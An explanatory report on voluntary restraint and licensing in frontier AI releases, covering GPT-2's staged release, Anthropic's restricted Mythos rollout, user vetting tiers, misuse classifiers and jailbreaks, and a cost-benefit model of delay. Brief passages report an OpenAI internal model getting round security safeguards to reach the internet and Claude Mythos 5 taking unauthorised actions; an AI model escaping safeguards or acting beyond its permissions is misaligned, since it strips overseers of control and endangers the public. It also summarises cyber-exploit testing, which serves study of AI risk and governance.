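# Voluntary Restraint in Releasing Frontier AI Models, and How It Relates to Licensing

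## What restraint and licensing each mean for a model release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Few companies can build one; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. The same model can draft a contract, write software and search a computer network for weaknesses, so its developer has to decide when to release it, who may use it and for what purposes. No US statute requires the developer to ask permission before releasing it.

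Voluntary restraint is a developer's choice to delay, narrow or withhold a release that the law permits. It is still voluntary if the developer does it to please customers or to head off a law. Licensing is a legal requirement that a public authority approve a model before it goes on the market. The authority can refuse approval or withdraw it later.

Some writers define "frontier" models partly by the danger they could pose. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, reserves the term for highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. The definition includes "could" because many of the precautions the paper proposes apply before anyone knows what a new model can do. A model can lead the field in capability without meeting this definition, so the choice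 of definition affects which models a rule covers.

### How a model leaves its developer

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open releases, explains that the weights capture what the model has learned and determine how it behaves. Release means making the model available outside the company that built it. The company can offer the model through an app, such as a chatbot. It can sell access through an API, an interface that lets other firms' software send requests to the model and receive its answers. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release. People often call such models "open source", though the training data and code usually stay private.

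With an app or an API, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can watch for abuse, close an account, change how the model responds or switch it off for everybody. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a few selected customers on a hosted service because, if a problem appears, the developer can update or shut down every running copy with little disruption.

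A developer that releases a model's weights openly loses much of its control over the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot reverse the decision. The developer cannot see who runs the copies, and fixes reach only the people who choose to install them. Users can retrain a copy until it no longer refuses dangerous requests, then share the altered version. The framework, produced by two organisations including the Chinese model developer Z.AI, also describes benefits of open weights. Outside researchers can inspect the model, organisations can keep sensitive data on their own premises, and small firms can build on the work of large ones. The framework also notes that the largest models need so much computing power that the risk of misuse comes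 mainly from well-resourced groups.

A developer can cut off access to a hosted model, but even then it cannot recall what people have already copied or learned from it. In March 2023, according to Anderljung and colleagues, researchers at Stanford used sample answers from an OpenAI model to train an imitation for less than $600. The imitation fell short of the original, but OpenAI could not have recalled it by changing its own service.

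### The forms restraint takes

Delay is the simplest form. A finished model waits while its developer tests it or strengthens its safeguards, and then goes out in full.

In a staged release, the developer releases a model in steps. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI released in four increasingly large sizes over nine months in 2019. The company used the time to study possible harms, both on its own and with outside partners. A developer can also widen access by audience, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes giving auditors and expert testers a model before the public gets it. Another option is to offer hosted access first and release the weights later. Stability AI began that way in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, but lost control of the schedule when the weights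 leaked 12 days after the hosted release. There is no standard interval between stages. Serious research on a model's effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

Restricted access means release only to selected or vetted users, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. General release is open to anyone who accepts the ordinary terms of use. A developer can restrict access to weights as well as to a hosted service, but restrictions on weights are easily broken. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted the files on several websites.

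A developer can also release a model widely but block some of its capabilities, by training it to refuse certain requests or filtering them out. Anderljung and colleagues treat this as the middle option between releasing a model without limits and not releasing it at all. If the model's weights are open, others can remove the block with further training.

A company may withhold a model in one country while selling it elsewhere. If it does so because the model would be illegal in that country, it is complying with the law rather than exercising restraint. Open weights are again a difficult case, because once the file is public in one country, people in other countries can get it too.

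A developer that withholds a model completely gives no one outside the company access to it. The model may still affect the world, because the developer can use it to create products or inventions and sell them.

Real decisions can be hard to classify. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause delays public access but does not by itself rule out restricted access for selected customers.

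### Restraint in training and in internal use

The same day, Amodei also announced limits that did not concern release. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of data. The delay does not change the availability of the company's current models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

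Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. This restraint applies to internal use, so a customer might never notice it.

Holding back a release limits what outsiders can do with a model, while limits on internal use slow development of the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days if other research continued. It also estimates that the 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the wait stayed in force while AI took over that research. Both estimates come from a model of an uncertain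 future. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei was considering the commercial race rather than when dangerous systems arrive, and six weeks can be a large part of a company's lead while doing little to delay those systems.

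The line between internal use and release is not sharp. Staff use a model and hired testers try it before its general release, as Anderljung and colleagues observe. Thieves can also steal the weights of a model that its developer has not released.

### What makes a rule a licence

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether humans lose control of a model depends in part on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". Licensing, which here means a government's permission to act, is the strictest way to require it. It is unrelated to the copyright licence that comes with a downloaded model and sets out how people may use it.

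A licensing rule must define which models require approval. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with models trained using more than some very large amount of computation, but conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a regulation. The rule must also set a standard for developers to meet, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and scrutiny by outside experts. It needs an authority that can refuse approval before release and revoke it later if new facts emerge. To be binding, it also needs penalties for releasing a model without a licence.

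The last part is appeal, a way to contest a refusal before someone other than the official who issued it. Amodei wants the government to be able to block releases, but through a defined administrative process that guards against arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but is less hopeful about the process, because disputed judgement calls look unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment.

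A licence requires a company to get approval before it releases a model. Under most other regulation, the company can release the model without approval, and a supervisory authority can punish it after it breaks a safety rule. An understaffed licensing authority will therefore delay safe models, because they stay unreleased until it acts, while an understaffed supervisory authority will miss dangerous ones.

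A licensing authority that revokes its approval of a hosted model can order the company to shut it down. If it revokes approval of an open-weight model, it can stop the company from distributing the weights, but neither it nor the company can recall the copies people have already downloaded. Approval of an open-weight release is therefore final for practical purposes, which is a reason to set a higher bar for it.

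A government could license development as well as release. A release licence alone would not have covered Anthropic's training delay or its 14-day wait, because both concern models that nobody outside the company can use.

### Arrangements between the two

Sometimes a small change turns restraint into licensing. A developer exercises restraint when it sorts its users into tiers and gives the better vetted more powerful access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a similar system of tiers run by regulators. Users might face much the same restrictions, but the company would no longer decide who gets access.

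Promises that companies make in public come closest to pure restraint. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). President Trump also signed it, but that did not make the commitments binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". The vice president spoke that day of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

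In third-party certification, an independent body checks a company against a published standard and issues a certificate, which customers may come to demand. The company can still release a model without one. Anderljung and colleagues thought certification was too weak on its own for frontier models but useful as groundwork, because later regulation often reuses the standards and the trained assessors.

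In voluntary government review, the state is the outside reviewer. For example, the US executive order of June 2026 lets developers give officials limited access to a model for a short time before release. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) argues that such review helps both sides learn about risks, but that accountability usually also requires standards, transparency and independent evaluation. The organisation runs self-regulation programmes for American industries, so it has an interest in recommending them. The distinction still holds, because a government can study a model closely without having any say over its release.

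Disclosure rules legally require a company to publish or report facts about its models, but leave the release decision to the company. California's SB 53, for example, requires frontier developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. It gives no official the power to block a model, so a company could comply fully and still release one that its own safety staff think is dangerous.

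Licensing can also be de facto, meaning that a government controls releases as a licensing authority would, even though no statute creates a licence. It can do this with powers meant for other purposes, such as export controls. The American government used these on 12 June 2026 over the cybersecurity implications of Anthropic's latest models.

The table sets these arrangements side by side. For open weights, "reverse" can mean only an end to further distribution by the developer.

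| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who decides on release | Who can reverse the decision | What happens to a company that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary restraint, including public promises | The developer, alone or with others | The developer | The developer | Damage to its reputation; possibly a consumer-protection case if it misled customers |
| Third-party certification | A standards body or industry group | The developer; the certifier controls only the certificate | The developer | It goes without the certificate and may lose customers |
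| Voluntary government review | Government testers, for the test only | The developer | The developer | No legal penalty for declining |
| Disclosure rules | Legislators, for what the company must report | The developer | The developer | Penalties for failing to report, none for the release itself |
| Supervision after release | Legislators or a regulator | The developer | The developer, or a regulator with power to deny market access | Fines, public naming, exclusion from the market |
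| De facto licensing | Officials, sometimes without a published text | Officials, in effect | The same officials, or a court | Penalties under whichever other law the officials rely on |
| Licensing | Legislators or a regulator | The licensing authority, before release | The authority by revoking; an appeal body by overturning a refusal | Penalties for unlicensed release; loss of the licence |

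## How a developer restricts access to a model

To restrict access, a developer has to test what a model can do, judge whether the model is too dangerous for general release, choose who will get access anyway, and monitor how they use it. Later, it has to decide when to expand access. OpenAI tried an early version of this process with GPT-2 in 2019. Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 is a much fuller example, and the company's own documents describe most of the steps.

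### GPT-2 and the first staged release

GPT-2 was a model that continued a user's opening sentence, often for several convincing paragraphs. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but held back the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications". The company named fake news articles, online impersonation and the mass production of spam and abuse.

At first, OpenAI released the weights of only a small version, with 124 million parameters (individual weights). A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November. Between releases, the company shared larger versions with university researchers, who studied how readers responded to the generated text and how software might detect it.

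The schedule could work only while nobody else published an equivalent. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, computer scientists from Brown University, released their own model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. For more than two months, the public could download a rough equivalent of the model that OpenAI was still withholding.

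When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its detection software recognised about 95 per cent of the model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on without human judgement. OpenAI came to see staged release, combined with sharing among partners, as a foundation for responsible publication. The lack of strong evidence of misuse supports that view less than it appears to, because there is no way to tell from this episode whether the delay gave people time to prepare or GPT-2 was never much use to propagandists.

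### Testing the model

Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to attack computers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that this ability emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. A developer therefore may not know beforehand which dangerous abilities to test for.

One kind of test compares an old and a new model on the same task. The Anthropic researchers asked models to write exploits, code that uses a security flaw to make a computer do something its owner does not want, for flaws in the Firefox browser that had all been fixed in the next version. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while Claude Opus 4.6, the company's next-best model, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

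Other tests look for zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check and wrote a report. Another copy of the model then filtered out trivial findings. About a thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The work also required less expertise than before. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and had a working one the next morning.

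The company's researchers were most concerned that the model could carry out an attack from start to finish. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model found flaws, turned them into building blocks and combined those into complete attacks. The paper describes this ability as one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

Mythos Preview scored so highly on most of Anthropic's older benchmarks that they could no longer measure its progress. A model can also pass a test built on known flaws by remembering the answers, which is partly why the researchers turned to zero-days, flaws that were previously unknown. Outsiders cannot easily check the results, because more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unrepaired when Anthropic published them and the company kept the details secret. For some flaws it published cryptographic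 hashes, which let readers confirm later that it already had the evidence. It also hired security contractors, who reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of them.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later ran its own tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model improved on earlier ones, with significant gains in simulated attacks that take many steps. In the same tests, the model could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. Epoch AI, a research group, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found a major advance in writing exploits. This outside evidence supports Anthropic on the ability that worried it most, but gives a more modest picture of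 what the model could do unaided in April 2026.

### Comparing the results with a threshold

Ideally a developer decides before testing what result would make it hold a model back. Anthropic sets its limits in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties levels of capability to safeguards. If a model reaches the policy's threshold for chemical and biological weapons, for example, the company commits to filters, access controls and a set level of security, whatever its competitors do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy's third version, also describes thresholds for sabotage by a model and for automated research.

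None of these thresholds concerns cyberattacks. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos Preview, the technical report that accompanied the model, that its scaling policy had not required the restriction. The company held the model back on a judgement made outside that policy. Thresholds fail most plainly when, as in this case, a danger arises that none of them covers.

A company can also rewrite its thresholds. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level even if other developers did nothing. The third version dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set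 of commitments". That is a little too harsh, given the safeguards that GovAI lists as unconditional, but Anthropic can revise those too.

### Who decides

Anthropic's policy provides for vetoes over big advances in capability. According to thezvi, those who hold them include the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. All of them are part of the company's own governance. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no regulator could have demanded the restriction of Mythos Preview, and no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing it widely. The article calls Anthropic's choices reasonable but warns that the next company's may not be.

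An internal release decision can go wrong even when everyone is careful. The people making it are responsible for the company's revenue as well as its safety, and they rely on evidence from their own staff. A veto helps only if someone is willing to use it when colleagues want to release the model.

### Choosing the first users

Anthropic announced its restricted release, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. Its eleven launch partners were large organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. The choice makes sense because when the maintainer of a widely used program fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits.

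According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), partners could use Mythos Preview to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After those ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Partners agreed to share lessons where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. It said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

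A developer that chooses who can use its model may choose badly or leave out people who need it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Anthropic came to think that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would probably need the most advanced tools. Fifty partners could protect a great deal of shared software, but their repairs did little for a hospital or water company with its own unusual systems.

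Unauthorised users can also gain access to a restricted model. Later in April, according to Just Security, reports emerged that a group of them had got into Mythos and other Anthropic models. Each new partner adds staff, contractors and accounts through which someone might get in. Theft of the weights would be worse, because Anthropic could not then switch the model off. Starting in early April, the company moved many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to work on security, reliability and privacy. In a later post quoted by Gizmodo, it said Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

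### Vetting at a larger scale

A company can choose fifty partners by hand, but it needs a procedure to handle thousands of applicants. Anthropic already ran a Cyber Verification Program that relaxed the safeguards on its less powerful models for security professionals. On 6 October 2026 it expanded the programme to include Mythos models and divided access into three tiers. Members of Project Glasswing were to move into the highest tier. The table is based on Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*.

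| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Number of users | Target time for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised practice attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
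| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids; research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individual applicants show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details. For Red Team Access, a company's testers also need evidence of competence, such as professional certificates or a redacted report of an earlier test, and the company must attest that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use. Anthropic reviews every application for the top tier together with the US government, so officials already help decide who may use a private company's model. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

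Vetting confirms who applicants are and what work they have done, but it is weaker evidence of what they will do next. Anyone who steals a vetted user's login also gains that user's access. Part of the procedure relies on the applicant's word, since organisations attest to their own security controls. Stricter checks would catch more impostors but delay legitimate defenders, who already have to queue for Red Team Access.

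OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026, two months before Project Glasswing. OpenAI kept its main models on general sale with safeguards against misuse, and relaxed those safeguards for security users who verified their identity. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version for vetted users only that refuses fewer requests for defensive work. Anthropic, by contrast, at first withheld a model from everyone outside a chosen group, including people who wanted it for ordinary programming. OpenAI's approach denied ordinary customers less, but it relied earlier on filters that could tell defenders from attackers. By June, Axios was describing both companies' systems as having two tiers, with a safeguarded model for the public and a less restricted one for vetted users.

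### Watching what users do

Developers monitor use mainly with classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan requests and answers for signs of misuse. A classifier can block an exchange or only flag it. *Project Glasswing*, a set of third-party notes on the system card, reports that in the project of the same name, classifiers monitored partners' use without blocking it. Anthropic had chosen those partners to look for ways to break into software, so blocking that work would have defeated the purpose.

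Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company blocks most cybersecurity work on its general models. A request to test whether a flaw is exploitable looks much the same whether it comes from a defender or a criminal, so a filter strict enough to stop attackers also turns away honest users. Even vetted users run into refusals for work that their tier permits.

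Determined users also look for jailbreaks, ways of wording a request so that the safeguards fail. Anthropic pays outsiders to find them and trains new classifiers on artificial examples, a method it first described for requests about weapons of mass destruction. It also reviews past use. Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days by default, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, its product page for the latest version. Some customers are exempt, usually because their data is sensitive, and Anthropic stores nothing from them. It is therefore less likely to notice an attack spread over many innocent-looking requests from these customers.

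### Deciding when to widen access

From the start, Anthropic made wider release depend on better safeguards, which it planned to test and improve on a less dangerous model first. Meanwhile, it gave more defenders access, adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June. Many were in power, water, healthcare and communications. All the organisations had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

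Anthropic also conceded in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for general release. By 9 June it had nevertheless launched Claude Fable 5, a version for the general public. Anthropic had said that it was difficult to make safeguards both strong and precise, and with Fable 5 it gave up some precision. Its head of product management for research told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the safeguards might block some legitimate security work. Access to the unrestricted version, Mythos 5, remained limited to vetted partners and was interrupted when the US government imposed export controls.

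In August Anthropic began letting customers have Mythos 5 scan their code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs, without letting them type instructions to the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour happens when a malicious user can steer the model, and that a user who receives only a patch has little ability to do so. This protection depends on the product built around the model staying within its narrow task, so Anthropic and its partners also check for abuse there.

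The three tiers followed in October. Anthropic now sells Fable 5.2 to the public and offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Vetted customers pay $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the planned price of Mythos Preview.

Progress was slower on a separate test, whether defenders have repaired enough flaws. The first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by 22 May. The hard part had become checking, reporting and repairing them. Anthropic (2026) admitted on 8 October, when it launched a further programme for defenders, that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough. Two days earlier, it had opened Mythos models to many more applicants. Better filters were one reason. Competition was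 probably another, since the company had predicted in June that many rivals would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If defenders were going to lose their advantage anyway, there was reason to give more of them access quickly.

The weakness of this last step is that the developer both sets the test and judges the result. In June, Anthropic asked for "highly robust" safeguards without giving a numerical threshold, so an outsider could not have determined whether Fable 5 passed.

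### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

Five months after Fable 5, Anthropic judged that its safeguards had fallen behind again. Only one of the measures that Amodei announced on 30 November restrains release. It pauses the general release of new frontier models until the company improves its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Johnson (2026) quotes that passage in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, but then gives the length of the pause as six weeks. The extract from the essay that StanislavKrym posted makes clear that the six weeks apply to the delay in pretraining. The release pause has no set end date. Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

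The pretraining delay does not restrain release, though it may make the next model arrive later. Its stated purpose was to gain time to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

The 14-day wait restrains research on later models. Amodei presents it as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). He suggests that legislation require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The 14-day wait alone would not stop the company from selling a new model during those two weeks. Anthropic also disclosed another limit on internal use, which restricted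 its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Outsiders can check some of these measures much more easily than others. Customers will notice whether a new model goes on general sale, but they cannot see whether a training run has started. Lifland points out that other research continued during the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and be using the delay for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a pretence. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including staff of the testing organisation METR, much the same access to its models as its own employees have, so they are better placed than the public to find out.

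## What a company gains and loses by withholding a model

Anthropic says it paused for safety reasons. A developer may also withhold a model because it fears lawsuits, lacks the chips to run it or wants to keep it from rivals. Companies seldom announce such motives, so outsiders have to infer them from what the companies do. Each motive would lead a developer to widen access at a different time, so the motives can be roughly checked against the events of 2026.

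### What withholding costs

The most obvious loss from withholding a model is sales. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. A delayed release forfeits only part of that, because customers keep buying the older models. The company loses any extra money those customers would have paid for the better model, and any new customers it would have attracted.

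Rivals also catch up during the delay. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), a note for investors, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks at six to 12 months. Taken literally, that figure means a six-week wait uses up 8 to 15 per cent of the lead. PitchBook thinks the cost of switching suppliers protects Anthropic for longer, because firms have built its coding tools deep into their own systems. A developer with customers like these can wait longer than one whose customers move to the highest-scoring model.

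A company that withholds a model also learns little about how people use it. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* argues that real-world use is the most powerful way to improve a model, and that this is a major reason AI companies subsidise their subscriptions so heavily. It cites an estimate that a $200 plan buys $8,000 worth of use of Anthropic's Claude models.

Before its shares began trading in November, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration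 Statement* (2026). Its directors can therefore defend a costly delay more easily than the directors of an ordinary company could.

### The decision as a calculation

Suppose a developer has finished a model and is thinking of holding it back for a while. Waiting is worthwhile if

R < H + L + C

where R is the expected revenue lost by waiting, H is the expected harm to other people that the delay avoids, L is the legal and reputational cost to the developer that it avoids, and C is the competitive loss that it avoids, for instance from rivals copying the model. "Expected" means the size of each loss multiplied by its probability. The terms on the right include only what the delay itself prevents. If attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere, withholding this one prevents little harm.

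In this example with invented numbers, a developer needs six months to finish a model's safeguards and can either release the model now or wait.

- The model would bring in an extra $200 million a month, falling to $100 million once a rival sells an equal model.
- While any model this capable is on sale with unfinished safeguards, there is a 1 per cent chance each month of a major attack. An attack would cost outsiders $20 billion and the developer whose model the attackers used another $5 billion in damages and lost business.
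- Copying by rivals would cost the developer $30 million a month until they have an equal model of their own.
- The rival will release its model as soon as it is ready, with weak safeguards. Attackers would then be equally likely to use either model on sale.
- If the rival reaches the market first, the developer permanently loses customers worth $500 million.

| Effect of waiting six months, in millions of invented dollars | Rival 12 months behind | Rival three months behind |
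|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost during the delay | 1,200 | 900 |
| Customers lost permanently | 0 | 500 |
| Harm to outsiders avoided | 1,200 | 600 |
| Legal and reputational cost avoided | 300 | 225 |
| Loss from copying avoided | 180 | 90 |
| Net result of waiting | +480 | −485 |

The developer does better to wait if the rival is a year behind, but if the rival is three months behind, waiting six months loses money and prevents only half as much harm. The developer would still be $240 million better off waiting three months and releasing its model on the same day as the rival than releasing at once. In this example, a close rival shortens the worthwhile delay but doesn't eliminate it. Anthropic estimated in June that many rivals would have comparable models in 6 to 12 months, which falls between the two columns.

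The answer also depends on the estimated chance of an attack. If that chance were half a per cent a month instead of 1 per cent, the developer should release the model at once, even with its rival a year behind. Nobody can measure such a probability that precisely, so the result depends heavily on who makes the estimate. The developer's values matter as much, because if it ignored harm to outsiders, it would release the model immediately in both cases.

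### Preventing harm

A developer that withholds a model for safety can be expected to widen access when its safeguards pass a test and narrow access when they fall short. Anthropic's public release of Claude Fable 5 with new safeguards in June 2026 fits the first half of that prediction, but only loosely, because the company had published no pass mark. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic reported that the safeguards sent no requests to a weaker model in at least 95 per cent of early sessions. Soon after the release, someone found a way round the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known.

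The second half fits Anthropic's November pause on general release, which the company attributed to inadequate misuse filters. Anthropic also gave up some capacity to build models. Nolan reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others.

Some earlier measures are even harder to explain as a bid for customers. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Product teams stopped developing new features, and the teams reassigned to security had to meet set criteria before returning to their old work (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). The company disclosed the training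 pause only at the start of September, whereas a company that wanted credit for it could have announced it when it began.

### Liability and reputation

A developer worried about lawsuits would likely prefer customers who sign contracts and accept responsibility for how they use the model. It would also likely relax its restrictions if insurers or legislators limited what it might have to pay. Anthropic's vetted tiers fit the first prediction, but a developer concerned only with safety would vet its users too.

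Anthropic treats liability as a serious business risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned investors that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. The claim that this risk led Anthropic to withhold a model remains an inference. Liability is also a poor deterrent to the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

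Reputation gives a developer reason to show restraint publicly, and competitors reason to copy it. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that other companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety central to the company's brand, but advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow releases or limit earnings from the best models.

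By September, OpenAI was also releasing models to selected partners first. Competition for staff and customers may have encouraged this policy, but OpenAI's models had also become more dangerous, which would have justified it too.

### Scarce computing capacity

A developer gains little by releasing a model that it lacks the chips to run. If a chip shortage is the reason for a restriction, access should widen when new chips arrive, even if the safeguards have not improved. The restriction should also affect ordinary programming as much as hacking, since both use the same chips.

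This motive is inferred, but it is plausible for the spring of 2026. One outside estimate in April was that Mythos would cost perhaps twice as much to run until Google's new generation of chips was available. In June Anthropic priced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 60 per cent less than it had planned to charge partners for Mythos Preview. Cheaper computing could explain both the lower price and part of the two-month wait.

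A shortage of chips does not explain the restrictions that remained, because the two models cost the same and Anthropic still put only Fable 5, the one with extra safeguards, on general sale. Concern about misuse would explain dividing customers that way.

### Keeping the model from rivals

Competitors can distill a released model by sending it many questions and training their own model on its answers. Stratechery argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have together lost tens of billions of dollars building models that cheaper ones, mostly Chinese, then imitate. A developer worried about distillation should sell only to customers it can identify, block suspicious bulk use, and relax these restrictions once its rivals have equally good models.

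Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available while it still believed it was months ahead of many rivals, which suggests that the risk of distillation was not reason enough to withhold the model altogether. The company did build defences against distillation into the model. It also secretly weakened Fable's help with building frontier AI systems. Fortune (2026) reports that users learned of this from a paragraph in a 319-page system card. Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, and said it did not want to speed up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards.

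*Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article, reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball called the secrecy "shockingly hostile". Anthropic soon changed the policy so that the model would tell users when it refused such a request or passed it to a weaker model. Slowing other developers was a documented aim of the restriction. Anthropic gave safety as its reason, but the restriction also protected its business.

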